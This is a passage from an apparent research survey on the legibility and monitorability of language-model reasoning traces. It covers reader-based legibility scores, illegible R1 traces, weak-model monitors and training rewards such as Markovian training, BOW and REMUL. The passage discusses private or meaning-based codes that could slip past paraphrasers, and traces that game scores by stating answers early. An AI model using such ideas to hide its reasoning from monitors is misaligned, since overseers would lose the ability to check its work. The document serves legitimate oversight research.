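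The siblings' arithmetic ability also matters. With the best checkpoints, siblings from the more accurate training method were better readers for all three models. Matching the siblings on accuracy reduced this advantage from 0.56 to 0.39 for Qwen, as expected if arithmetic skill explained part of it. For Llama and Gemma, the advantage remained after matching.

A more direct test for private language would be to have a model and its siblings each finish that model's cut-off traces without the question. If the model has a private code, it should do much better than its siblings. The project with the punctuation tails gives a small reason to doubt that such codes are unique to each model, because several of the same odd tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared under different random seeds in its high-temperature runs.

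### Checking that the models used their traces

Sullivan and Koller checked whether the models depended on their traces before treating the traces as reasoning. They measured the probability a model gave to its own answer after each part of the trace. This probability rose over the trace in nearly all runs, so the answers weren't already fixed at the start. The exceptions were among the Gemma SFT checkpoints chosen for matched accuracy.

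They then gave each model the original question with a trace of roughly the same length that it had written for a different question. If the model only needed room to compute, and the words didn't matter, its original answer should have remained likely. Instead, the probability of that answer fell in every run. In one RLVR run of each model, the average drop was 0.69 for Llama, 0.34 for Gemma and 0.90 for Qwen. In one of the matched Gemma SFT runs, the drop was only 0.05, so that model made little use of its traces, and it is doubtful that it belongs in the legibility comparison.

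This is good evidence that the answer depends on the trace's content, but weaker evidence that the model follows the reasoning. A model that only copied the last number in the trace would also pass the swap test.

### Other reasons for a low score

A reader can fail to predict the answer even when the trace's language is ordinary. Omitted facts are especially likely to cause this when the reader isn't shown the question. One SFT-trained Llama answered a question about shoes with "He bought 2 * 3 = 6 pairs" and then multiplied by 60. A reader shown only the first line can't know that a pair costs $60, because only the question gives the price. In Emmons and colleagues' terms, the text is legible but lacks coverage. A monitor who could see the question wouldn't have this problem.

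The position of the answer matters too, because the cuts fall at fixed fractions of the length. If the first half of a trace restates the question, it will contain less arithmetic by the halfway mark than a trace that starts calculating at once. The printed RLVR traces often have this kind of wordiness, but the effect can also favour RLVR. In the shoe question, the RLVR trace reaches $360 and then repeats it in another sentence, so a reader with 90% of the text has already seen the answer, while the SFT trace reaches $360 only at the end.

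Arithmetic errors can also lower the reader's score. If the target writes "6 × 60 = 320" and answers 320, a competent reader who sees only "6 × 60 =" will guess 360 and be marked wrong. Such errors must have been common, since the RLVR versions of Llama and Gemma got 77% and 88% of the questions wrong. Matching accuracy equalises the number of wrong answers but doesn't ensure that they come from the same kinds of mistake.

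It can be hard to tell whether a line is an error or a change of meaning. One RLVR-trained Llama wrote that Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, "which is 2 - 25 = 23", and correctly answered 23. The model may have been writing subtraction in the order of the English phrase, in which case the notation has drifted. An SFT-trained Gemma wrote "15 - 15 = 5" in a problem about cars and also correctly answered 5, but no obvious convention explains that equation. A reader who does the arithmetic as written will get the wrong answer in both cases.

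The readers were also very weak, with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Weakness alone can't create a gap, because the same readers were given both sets of traces, but it can enlarge one. The readers' training probably included many solutions in the style of GSM8K, and a small model may need that familiar style where a larger one could interpret "the shoes cost for each pair of shoes is 60". Sullivan and Koller average over three readers on the grounds that the three are unlikely to have drifted from human language in the same direction. Averaging helps with individual quirks but not with shared limitations. The readers are also not substitutes for people. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) describes compressed text that models can use to answer questions even though people find it hard to read.

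Finally, the answer may not yet be predictable when the trace is cut. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut traces after each step and had the target model continue 50 times from each cut. In one geometry problem, a single step that uncovered a sign error raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer from about 52% to about 94%. No reader should be confident of the answer before that step, however clear the writing. Sullivan and Koller had similar information because they had calculated each target's own confidence after every partial trace. Comparing the readers with the target at each cut would have removed much of this problem. Giving the readers the question would have supplied the omitted facts.

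### When success without the question is good news

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) treats an explanation as leaking if a reader can name the answer from it alone, while the legibility test treats this as success. Each approach makes sense for the texts it was designed for. A short explanation of an SNLI label can easily give away the label without giving a reason. A trace for a word problem is supposed to contain the whole calculation, which determines the answer, so a complete trace is bound to count as leaking under LAS.

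Applying either rule to the other's texts gives poor results. If every trace is a clear and complete derivation, LAS classes every item as leaking and is undefined. The legibility test has the opposite weakness, as two traces for the pen question show. Suppose the cuts fall at whole words:

| Trace | Cuts at which a reader could answer 39 |
|---|---|
| "4 boxes of 12 is 48, and 48 less 9 is 39." | 1 of 10 (90%) |
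| "It is 39. Let me go through this carefully. Yes, 39 seems right." | 7 of 10 (30% to 90%) |

The trace with no reasoning scores seven times as high. Training a model to maximise the area under $L(p)$ would reward it for giving the answer in the first line.

Sullivan and Koller didn't train on the score, and their check on the models' growing confidence makes it unlikely that many traces contained the answer early. In general, though, a reader's success from the trace alone is ambiguous unless we know what the reader relied on. One could score only the cuts made before the answer first appears. The empty trace would then lose all seven of its points, while the honest trace would keep its point at 90%, where the reader has "48 less 9" and still has to subtract.

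### Illegible passages in larger models

The drift in these small models is mild, and Sullivan and Koller say it falls well short of the illegible text in some frontier models' traces. For larger models, they cite *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), which reported nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning. When Jose removed the illegible parts of DeepSeek-R1's traces and had the model continue from what remained, its accuracy dropped considerably. Sullivan and Koller infer that the passages were useful to the model and therefore legible to it.

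The inference is open to question. *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, the study that rewarded divergence, points out that a trace with pieces cut out is unlike anything the model would normally write, which alone could lower accuracy even if the missing pieces contained no information. It suggests training two copies of the base model, one on the original traces and one on traces without the gibberish, and comparing the results.

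A later replication also casts doubt on the illegible passages themselves. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the same 100 graduate-level science questions, with three attempts at each. The main change was the model's hosting provider, from Targon to Novita. GPT-4o graded the traces in both cases, with higher scores for less legible text.

| | Targon (original data) | Novita (re-run) |
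|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5 for illegibility, whereas Jose had reported scores above 7 for 29.4% of traces. The accuracy gap between Novita and Targon was largest on the questions where the original traces had been hardest to read. Among questions with an average illegibility of at least 7, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Targon had most likely configured the model badly, so much of the gibberish probably came from a faulty server rather than from what R1 learned in training.

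Jose found this convincing and replied that the paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims". Jose still found the evidence that models get some use out of illegible reasoning interesting, and believed, without much confidence, that the results for a Qwen model depended less on the provider. Jose also made the fair point about the accuracy figures that illegible reasoning might be worse than legible reasoning but still better than none. The replication didn't repeat the removal test, so that result stands, subject to the doubts about deletion and the server. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports further difficulty in reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and problems with using AI judges to detect it.

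Gibberish can also come from chance in sampling. A model chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, and there are so many extremely unlikely tokens that one is sometimes chosen. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives examples of an unrelated character, such as a Tibetan letter, interrupting a sensible sentence where the most probable next token was often "the". The text mostly continued as if the character weren't there. In the worst version of the model, the detector flagged 19.9% of responses, and excluding extremely improbable tokens cut this to 0.1%. ZAYA1's developers still don't consider the gibberish harmless, because when a trace with a stray token ends in a right answer, RLVR makes the whole trace more likely, including the stray token.

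The models that wrote "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" seem to have been at this stage. The researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and rewarded varied output. Accuracy on GSM8K held steady or rose as the number of odd tokens increased, and the reasoning between them stayed readable. A model might start to use such tokens with longer training, but there was no sign of this in these runs.

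Paraphrasing disrupts a trace less than deletion does, because the model always continues from fluent text without gaps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes passing a trace through a paraphraser after every step or every few steps and letting the model continue from the new wording. If performance doesn't drop, the model probably doesn't depend on anything the paraphraser couldn't interpret. For Siobhan's jewels, a paraphraser might turn "2 - 25 = 23" into "25 less 2 is 23", and the model should still answer 23. The test would miss a code based on meaning rather than wording. If a model wrote about sunny weather to encode addition and rain to encode subtraction, a careful paraphraser would preserve the code by keeping the weather the same.

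## Traces of twelve reasoning models, continued by weaker models

Sullivan and Koller trained their own small models and hid the question from the readers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, by Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, tests existing reasoning models instead, and its readers see the question along with part of the trace. The standard of success also differs, because the reader has to reach the correct answer, $y$, whatever the target model answered.

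The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on three sets of questions: MATH (5,000 competition problems), GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions) and LSAT (1,598 logic puzzles from law school admissions tests). They left out proprietary models because companies release only summaries of those models' reasoning. The 12 models differ in size, developer and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of RLVR or any other training method.

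### What the weak model sees

The main readers are Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. Each receives general instructions, the problem as a user message, and the first part of the target model's trace as the start of its own reply. Nothing in this input identifies the text as another model's work or asks for a prediction. The reader continues the trace for up to 1,024 tokens. If the continuation contains no recognisable answer, the program adds "The answer is" and lets the reader write a little more. Llama needed this step for about 98% of GPQA and LSAT continuations but fewer than 1% of MATH continuations.

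The researchers repeat this after every three sentences of the trace. For the pen question, a reader might have to continue from "4 boxes of 12 is 48, and" to an answer. The readers need the help because they solved only 20% to 27% of the problems in each set on their own.

### First-order and second-order utility

Let $f_i^{(r)}(x)$ be 1 if reader $r$ gets the right answer from the first $x$% of trace $i$, and 0 if not. The researchers group the cuts into 50 bins, $X = \{2, 4, \dots, 100\}$, averaging where several cuts share a bin and interpolating where a bin is empty. With $R$ for the set of readers and $N$ for the number of traces, first-order transfer utility is essentially the reader's mean accuracy over all the cuts:

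$$U_1 = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^{(r)}(x)$$

Second-order transfer utility looks at where each reader first succeeds. Let $h_r(x)$ be the share of traces on which reader $r$'s first right answer comes at $x$, leaving out traces on which it never succeeds. Then

$$U_2 = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\frac{-\sum_{x} h_r(x)\ln h_r(x)}{\ln |X|}$$

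The numerator is entropy, which is zero when all the first successes fall in one bin and highest when they are spread evenly. Dividing by $\ln|X|$ makes the maximum 1.

Here are two invented traces for the pen question, with only five cuts and a reader who can't solve the problem alone:

| Trace | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | $U_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names 39 at once, then adds filler | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
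| Works up to 39 steadily | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The trace with no reasoning scores better. The researchers intend $U_2$ as a check on this, but a single trace has only one first success, so $U_2$ is zero for both traces. Only a collection of traces can have a nonzero $U_2$. If five traces for five questions all contain the answer from the start, every first success comes at 20% and $U_2$ is still zero. If the reader first reaches the answer at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of five steady traces, $U_2$ is 1 and the average $U_1$ is 0.6.

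However, five steady traces that all became clear at 60% would also score zero, and five traces of filler that abruptly stated the answer at five different points would score 1. $U_2$ measures how much the point of first success varies between traces rather than steady progress within each trace.

It also depends heavily on length, with a correlation of −0.91. Lucky guesses may partly explain this. GPQA questions have four choices, so a reader who guesses independently at each cut has a 76% chance of being right at least once in the first five. Those five cuts all fall near the start of a trace of several hundred sentences, so the first successes bunch there, whereas four cuts cover the whole length of a 12-sentence trace.

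### Accuracy and utility compared

The table averages each model's results over the three datasets, with ranks for first-order utility in brackets.

| Target model | Accuracy | Tokens per trace | First-order utility | Second-order utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1,462 | 43.0% (11) | 77.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2,141 | 43.6% (9) | 76.2% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 4,312 | 61.2% (1) | 71.7% |
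| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4,767 | 56.9% (3) | 68.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 3,099 | 43.3% (10) | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 3,747 | 47.8% (6) | 68.4% |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 960 | 41.8% (12) | 85.6% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 5,716 | 60.3% (2) | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 3,372 | 48.0% (5) | 71.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 696 | 44.0% (8) | 90.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 3,783 | 52.5% (4) | 71.4% |
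| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 686 | 45.1% (7) | 89.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, traces from the highest-performing and the most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility. That fits the two GPT-OSS models, although only one point separates eighth place from eleventh. It doesn't fit Kimi-K2-Thinking, which is third in accuracy and first in utility, or DeepSeek-R1, which is fourth in accuracy and third in utility. The Gemma models write the shortest traces and rank seventh and eighth in utility.

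The paper's main figure for this trade-off is a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order utility, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to −0.36. It treats each model's result on each dataset as a separate point, 36 in all, so it includes differences between the datasets. The target models were much more accurate on MATH than on GPQA, while the readers did better on GPQA, where they could guess among four choices. The correlation is weaker within each dataset, at about −0.3 for MATH and −0.1 for the other two, and it is −0.17 across the 12 averages in the table. The narrow interval is also misleading, because it comes from resampling traces and so reflects only how precisely the researchers measured these 12 models. A different 12 models could give quite a different correlation.

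Two features of the design may have produced some of the negative correlation. The researchers capped each response at 8,192 tokens, which probably lowered the accuracy of the models that write most, and long traces tend to have high utility. OpenReasoning, for example, averaged 6,816 tokens on GPQA and got only 29% right. The paper is also unclear about which problems it used for the utility scores. It says it compares models only on problems that all 12 solved. But its analysis of early answers covers 49,991 correct MATH traces, and the shared problems can't account for more than 24,000 traces, because QwQ solved only 40% of the problems. If the utility scores use the larger set, more accurate models were scored on harder problems.

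### Length, early answers and other readers

Trace length predicts first-order utility far better than accuracy does, with a pooled correlation of 0.69. This correlation is partly a product of the measure, which cuts each trace at percentages of its length. A tenth of an average OpenReasoning trace on GPQA is about 680 tokens, nearly as long as a whole trace from Gemma-3-12B. The researchers also cut GPQA traces by tokens instead of sentences, and the rankings stayed similar (correlations of 0.78 and 0.80 for the two readers). Cutting by tokens removes any advantage from long sentences, but a tenth of a long trace still contains more text than a tenth of a short one.

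As a further control, they used a regression to subtract the part of utility that length predicts, and found that the remainder correlated with the original score at 0.73. That is close to what the arithmetic guarantees, even if the remainder is pure noise. In a linear regression, if a score has an ordinary correlation of $r$ with length, its correlation with its own remainder is $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, which for 0.685 is 0.73. A better test is whether the remainder predicts something else, such as how well a monitor can check the traces.

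The more informative control was for answers that appear early. In half of the MATH traces where the detector found the answer, it first appeared at least 87% of the way through, and the figures for GPQA and LSAT are similar. The researchers recalculated first-order utility using only prefixes with no detected answer. The new ranking correlated with the old at 0.87 on MATH, 0.61 on GPQA and 0.92 on LSAT. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA, so its lead came largely from prefixes that already contained the answer. OpenReasoning came first on all three datasets. When the results are averaged over the datasets, GPT-OSS-120B drops to last place, and the correlation with accuracy across the 12 models strengthens to about −0.37. That supports the researchers' view of the trade-off better than their original ranking does, though 12 models are too few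 to settle it.

A model that can continue a partial reasoning trace can use it for more than copying the answer. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave small reasoning models partial traces for problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, and either forced an immediate answer or let the models continue. When these readers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first successes came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer, but when they could continue, 88% came before it. Cheng and colleagues also examined 494 partial traces that enabled a reader to solve a problem before the answer appeared. About half supplied a general approach and half supplied concrete intermediate results. Transfer utility allows free continuation, so it probably captures this kind of help, but it also depends more on what the reader can work out for itself than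 a measure that forces an immediate answer.

The choice of reader made little difference to the ranking of target models. Phi and Llama's rankings correlated at 0.80 or above on every dataset, and a much stronger reader, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed with Phi at 0.92 on a sample of MATH problems. But with Qwen2.5-14B as the reader, target models built on Qwen moved up two places on average on MATH. No human readers took part.

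### Whether weak models can check the traces

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether first-order utility predicts how well a weak model can monitor another model's reasoning. The monitor saw a problem and a complete trace, and had to judge whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some of the wrong traces contained natural errors, on problems that most of the target models had failed. For the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted a mistake into a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer.

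On MATH, utility correlated strongly with monitoring performance when Phi was the monitor. Across 11 of the target models, its correlation with precision (the share of flagged traces that were really wrong) was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. For F1, which also accounts for missed errors, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.81. Adjusting for length lowered these to 0.75 and 0.58, so utility seems to carry information beyond length. The researchers measured utility on correct traces, and a monitor that can follow a correct trace should be less likely to flag it by mistake.

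The other results are weaker. With Llama as the monitor, the correlation with F1 for inserted errors on MATH was −0.61, but Llama did worse than chance at this task. On LSAT, utility predicted Phi's precision on inserted errors but not how many it detected. On GPQA, no link remained after adjusting for length. Phi was barely better than chance there, presumably because checking graduate-level science requires facts that a small model lacks.

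The results for GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, show why this matters for oversight. Phi caught 77% of the errors inserted into its traces but only 35% of its natural errors, compared with 88% and 73% for Kimi-K2-Thinking. Some of this difference may arise because the problems that GPT-OSS-120B fails are likely to be especially hard.

### The right answer and the model's answer

Transfer utility uses only traces that led to the right answer, so it leaves out the target model's mistakes. Those are the only cases in which giving the correct answer differs from agreeing with the target model.

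Suppose two models both answer 57 to the pen question, and a reader continues each trace from just before its final number:

| Trace | Reader's answer | Correct? | Agrees with the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "48, and 9 more is" | 57 | No | Yes |
| "48, and 9 less is" | 39 | Yes | No |

Only the first trace explains the answer 57. Transfer utility excludes both traces, so the two models would get the same score if their traces were equally good whenever they answered correctly. Including wrong answers without changing how readers are scored would be worse, because the second trace would get the credit.

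Roytburg and colleagues did run such a test as a robustness check. They had the readers continue traces that ended in wrong answers, and still marked the readers' answers against the correct one. First-order utility fell by 33 points on average, but the ranking of the target models stayed fairly similar, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.81. The researchers argue that the ranking should have reversed if high-utility traces merely made answers easy to copy. The result is reasonable evidence against simple copying. But a reader who gets the right answer from such a trace has either departed from it or stopped reading before the mistake. A reader who gets a wrong answer may have reproduced the target model's error or made a new one, and only a reproduced error would suggest that the trace explains the target model's error.

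Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate these outcomes in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*. They gave readers a maths problem and a student's flawed working with the final answer removed, and told them to follow the student's logic without correcting it. Most readers received only this instruction, but the researchers fine-tuned one small Llama model for the task.

| Reader | Student's wrong answer | Correct answer | Another answer |
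|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6% | 70.4% | 8.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 50.6% | 20.3% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 4.6% | 25.2% |

Claude is by far the best reader when scored on correctness and Llama is the worst, but the order reverses when they are scored on agreement. Five worked examples raised Claude's agreement only to 25.7%. A capable reader can therefore make a trace look like a poor explanation of a mistake, because it corrects the mistake while continuing the trace. Fine-tuning reduces this problem, but it may also teach the reader which mistakes are common in the dataset, so some of Llama's agreement could come from the question rather than the trace.

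Correctness and agreement can also change separately during training. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) removed any explicit statement of the answer from reasoning traces and gave the same traces to five reader models. On 100 medical calculations, sharing a trace raised how often pairs of readers gave the same answer from 25% to as much as 66%, and the extra matches included shared wrong answers. Pal and colleagues then trained two small models with RLVR. With traces from one of them, a distilled DeepSeek model, the readers' accuracy was 30% before training and 29% after, while agreement between readers rose from 11% to 39%. A test of correctness alone would have missed this increase, which is the opposite of what one would expect if RLVR made traces harder to follow. But the agreement measure compares readers only with each other, so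 all five could agree on 39 when the model that produced the trace had answered 57.

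## Rewarding a trace for what a reader can predict from it

If training on answers alone makes traces harder to follow, one remedy is to add a reader to training and reward the model when the reader succeeds. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried an early version of this with GPT-4-family models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model only to get grade-school maths problems right. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging the model's work.

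Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier, which learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover earns the most reward for solutions that the verifier accepts and that are correct when its role is helpful, or incorrect when its role is sneaky. The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions. After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only on correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only on correctness.

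The verifier checks whether a solution is correct, which is a different task from predicting the prover's answer. Three other methods reward prediction directly.

### What each reader sees

*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) describes Markovian training, in which the model writes a trace and is rewarded for predicting the correct answer from the trace alone, without the question. In *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the model reads a passage and describes what the next word might be. A frozen scorer (a second model that training doesn't change) then tries to predict the word from that description. REMUL, the method in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, gives three listener models the question and the first part of a trace, and rewards the target model (the "speaker")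 when they reach its answer.

| Method | Path from question to reader | What the reader must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian training | question → trace → the model itself | the correct answer, $y$ |
| BOW | passage → trace → frozen scorer | the word that came next in the passage |
| REMUL | question → part of the trace → listeners, and also question → listeners | the speaker's answer, $\hat{y}$ |

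Only REMUL scores readers by agreement with the target model. The other two reward a trace for supporting an answer fixed in advance.

### Markovian training: answering without the question

The reward in Markovian training is

$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid z) - \ln \pi'(y \mid z')$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $z$ its trace, while $\pi'$ is a frozen copy of the original model and $z'$ the trace that copy wrote for the same question. If the trained model gives 39 a probability of 0.9 after reading its own trace of the pen question, and the frozen copy gives it 0.3, the reward is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

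As in RLVR, the same network writes and reads the trace, so it could develop a private code as the word selectors did. Viteri and colleagues expect plain reasoning to be easier for the model to find than a code, partly because they penalise the model for departing from how the frozen copy writes. They also limit traces to between 50 and 150 tokens on question-answering tasks.

The limit can't keep a short answer out of the trace. Viteri and colleagues argue instead that the model can't work out a hard answer while reading the question, so it has to reason in the trace. This argument is convincing for their arithmetic task, adding fifteen numbers, but less so for multiple-choice questions, where a model may know the answer at once.

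They compared the method with ordinary training, in which the model still has the question when it answers. They also damaged each model's traces by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or end, and measured how much accuracy fell. The last column shows how much more accuracy the Markovian model lost than the ordinarily trained one, averaged over all types and amounts of damage.

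| Dataset | Before training | Markovian | Question visible | Extra loss from damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | 25.0 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 11.2 |
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 4.4 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | −1.5 |

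Removing the question costs less accuracy than one might expect, about 3.6 points on average. In another task, the models continued Wikipedia articles. The extra loss there was 0.235 nats when the damage affected 20% of the trace and 0.981 when it affected all of it. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and losing one divides the probability by about 2.7.)

Viteri and colleagues take these results as evidence that the Markovian model relies more on its trace. It does, because it has nothing else to rely on. The comparison model can go back to the question when its trace is damaged, so a gap would appear even if the two models wrote identical traces. The arithmetic result is more informative, because replacing 20% of the characters in the trace made both models lose roughly half their correct answers. A model that can't do a task without writing out its working depends on its trace even when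 it can see the question.

Where the trace is cut also matters. On ARC-Challenge, cutting from the front lowered the Markovian model's score by 43.9 points more than the comparison model's, while cutting from the end lowered it by 6.9 points more. This suggests that the decisive information came early, as it would if the traces named an option first and then justified it. On GSM8K, the extra loss was 4.4 points for cuts from the front and 10.5 for cuts from the end, which is consistent with traces that work towards an answer.

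Jia and colleagues found another reason to be cautious about tests of this kind. One of their measures is how far a model's answer shifts when it can no longer use its trace. The shift was larger for the DeepSeek model, which acknowledged hints less often than Qwen did. Jia and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and concluded that the measure is unreliable on its own.

### Transfer to readers that never trained with the writer

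Other models shouldn't be able to use traces written in a private code, so Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's GSM8K traces to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. As training went on, the traces became more useful to all three, roughly in step with their usefulness to Llama. Viteri and colleagues point out that GPT-2 shouldn't be able to decode anything sophisticated.

This is good evidence against a private code, but it doesn't show that the other models followed the reasoning, because the printed traces state their answers. One trace adds fifteen numbers correctly, a step at a time, and then states the answer, 761. GPT-2 could presumably copy 761 without checking any of the additions. The frozen copy's trace for the same problem gives general advice about adding numbers and never starts the sum. Some of the reward must therefore come from reaching an answer within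 the token limit. Removing the stated answers before the transfer test, as Pal and colleagues did with their traces, would show how much the working itself helps.

A trace can also succeed by restating the question. In one Wikipedia example, the passage stops partway through a sentence about changes to a cell, at the letters "an", and the original text continues with "d death". The trained model's trace is a shortened copy of the passage that also stops at "an". The copy is very useful for predicting the next letters but contains no reasoning about them. Similarly, in the pen question, the trace "4 boxes of 12, gives away 9" would let a capable reader work out 39, even if the model had reached its answer some other way.

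Viteri and colleagues claim only that the trace is sufficient for the answer. They accept that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and write a justification afterwards.

### BOW: why the scorer must not see the passage

BOW gives the example of a passage about Mary, who works in a hospital and deals with patients and staff. The passage stops at "Mary is a". The actual next word is "nurse", but "doctor" would also fit. Shen and colleagues want the model to describe the plausible words fairly, whereas earlier methods reward it for arguing towards one. If $x$ is the passage, $z$ is the trace and $y$ is the first token of the actual next word, the core reward is $P(y \mid z)$, the probability that the frozen scorer assigns to $y$ given $z$.

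They prove that an ideal scorer with access to the passage would make the trace irrelevant to the reward. The proof is for a reward of $\ln P(y \mid x, z)$ and goes as follows:

1. The model writes the trace from the passage alone, without seeing the next word, and the trace has no effect on what that word is. For someone who knows the passage, the trace therefore adds no information about the word, so $P(y \mid x, z) = P(y \mid x)$.
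2. An ideal scorer uses exactly these probabilities. If "nurse" has a probability of 0.6 given the passage, the scorer gives it 0.6 after a thoughtful trace and 0.6 after a shopping list.
3. Every trace for this passage therefore earns the same reward, $r = \ln 0.6$.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the probability of a trace according to how its reward compares with that of other traces. When all the rewards are equal, the expected change is zero:

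$$\sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, r\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(z \mid x) = r\, \nabla_\theta \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x) = r\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards based only on the model's final answer, as in RLVR. If the answer no longer depends on the trace, the reward stops shaping the trace.

An ideal reader of the pen question would give 39 a probability of 1 before reading any trace, but a small model might give it 0.3 and raise that after reading "4 boxes of 12 is 48". A trace can therefore help a real scorer by supplying computation, even when it adds no new facts. The theorem is best read as a limit that scorers approach as they get better at answering from the question alone.

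Hiding the passage also doesn't fully solve the problem, because the trace can quote it. BOW's prompt asks for traces that make sense on their own, and several of the printed ones begin by quoting the passage word for word. A scorer reading such a trace can see the passage and, by the argument above, an ideal scorer would then ignore the rest. A quotation followed by filler would therefore get the same reward as one followed by careful reasoning. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that traces may repeat the passage, and claim only that any information the scorer uses must be in the trace. Scoring the traces with the quotations deleted would test whether the rest contributes anything.

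### How BOW's traces drifted towards naming the answer

When Shen and colleagues trained with the core reward alone, some traces listed only a few words or began to "wrap the current favorite answer in slightly longer prose". The form of the reward may be partly responsible, because it can favour traces that point only to the most likely word. Suppose the next word is "nurse" 60% of the time and "doctor" 40% of the time. If a trace leads the scorer to give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected reward is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. The expected reward rises to 0.6 if the trace leads the scorer to give "nurse" a probability of 1.

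A logarithmic reward would not have this effect, because the penalty for ruling out "doctor" would be enormous whenever "doctor" was the next word. The paper's argument that the reward encourages informative traces uses the logarithm, but training used the probability itself.

To counter the drift, the researchers subtract a breadth penalty:

$$R = P(y \mid z) - \alpha \sum_w \big| P(w \mid z) - P(w \mid x) \big|$$

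The sum compares the scorer's predictions from the trace with its predictions from the passage, over all candidate words $w$, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. In the example, the trace that points only to "nurse" is off by 0.4 on each word, so it loses 0.08 and ends up with 0.52, the same score as the balanced trace. With two candidate words, a trace that points only to the more likely word still scores higher than a balanced one whenever that word's probability is above $0.5 + \alpha$, or 60%. The thresholds in real training will differ, because the researchers flattened the scorer's predictions and kept only the top 100 tokens.

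The penalty brings the passage back into the reward without bypassing the trace, because the size of the penalty still depends on the trace. However, it pulls the trace towards whatever the scorer already expects. If the scorer is biased towards "nurse", a trace that treats the two jobs equally will lose reward.

Human annotators compared traces from four versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 150 passages. They chose the trace with the fullest reasoning about the possible next words, and the one whose description best matched the word they expected. They could choose more than one if there was a tie.

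| Version | Fullest reasoning | Closest to the expected word |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48% | 69% |
| Trained to name the exact word | 25% | 67% |
| BOW, core reward only | 52% | 81% |
| BOW with breadth penalty | 83% | 41% |

The core reward barely changed how full the reasoning seemed, so nearly all of that improvement came from the penalty. The penalty also halved the share of traces that best matched what people expected. One passage describes a thunderstorm approaching and ends "so I rolled up the". The core-reward model's trace covers several objects and gives "window" as the next word. The trace from the model with the penalty lists windows, curtains and tents, but predicts only that the next word will probably relate to weather, outdoor activities, rolling up, the setting, or phrases that continue the story, which rules out very little.

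The annotators could see the passage throughout, so their preferences show what people think of the traces, but not whether a person could predict the next word from a trace alone.

### REMUL: listeners who also see the question

REMUL cuts each trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Each of three listeners continues from each cut, so there are nine chances to match the speaker:

$$r_{match} = \sum_{L}\ \sum_{p \,\in\, \{0.25,\, 0.5,\, 0.75\}} \mathbb{1}\big[L(x, z^{(p)}) = \hat{y}\big]$$

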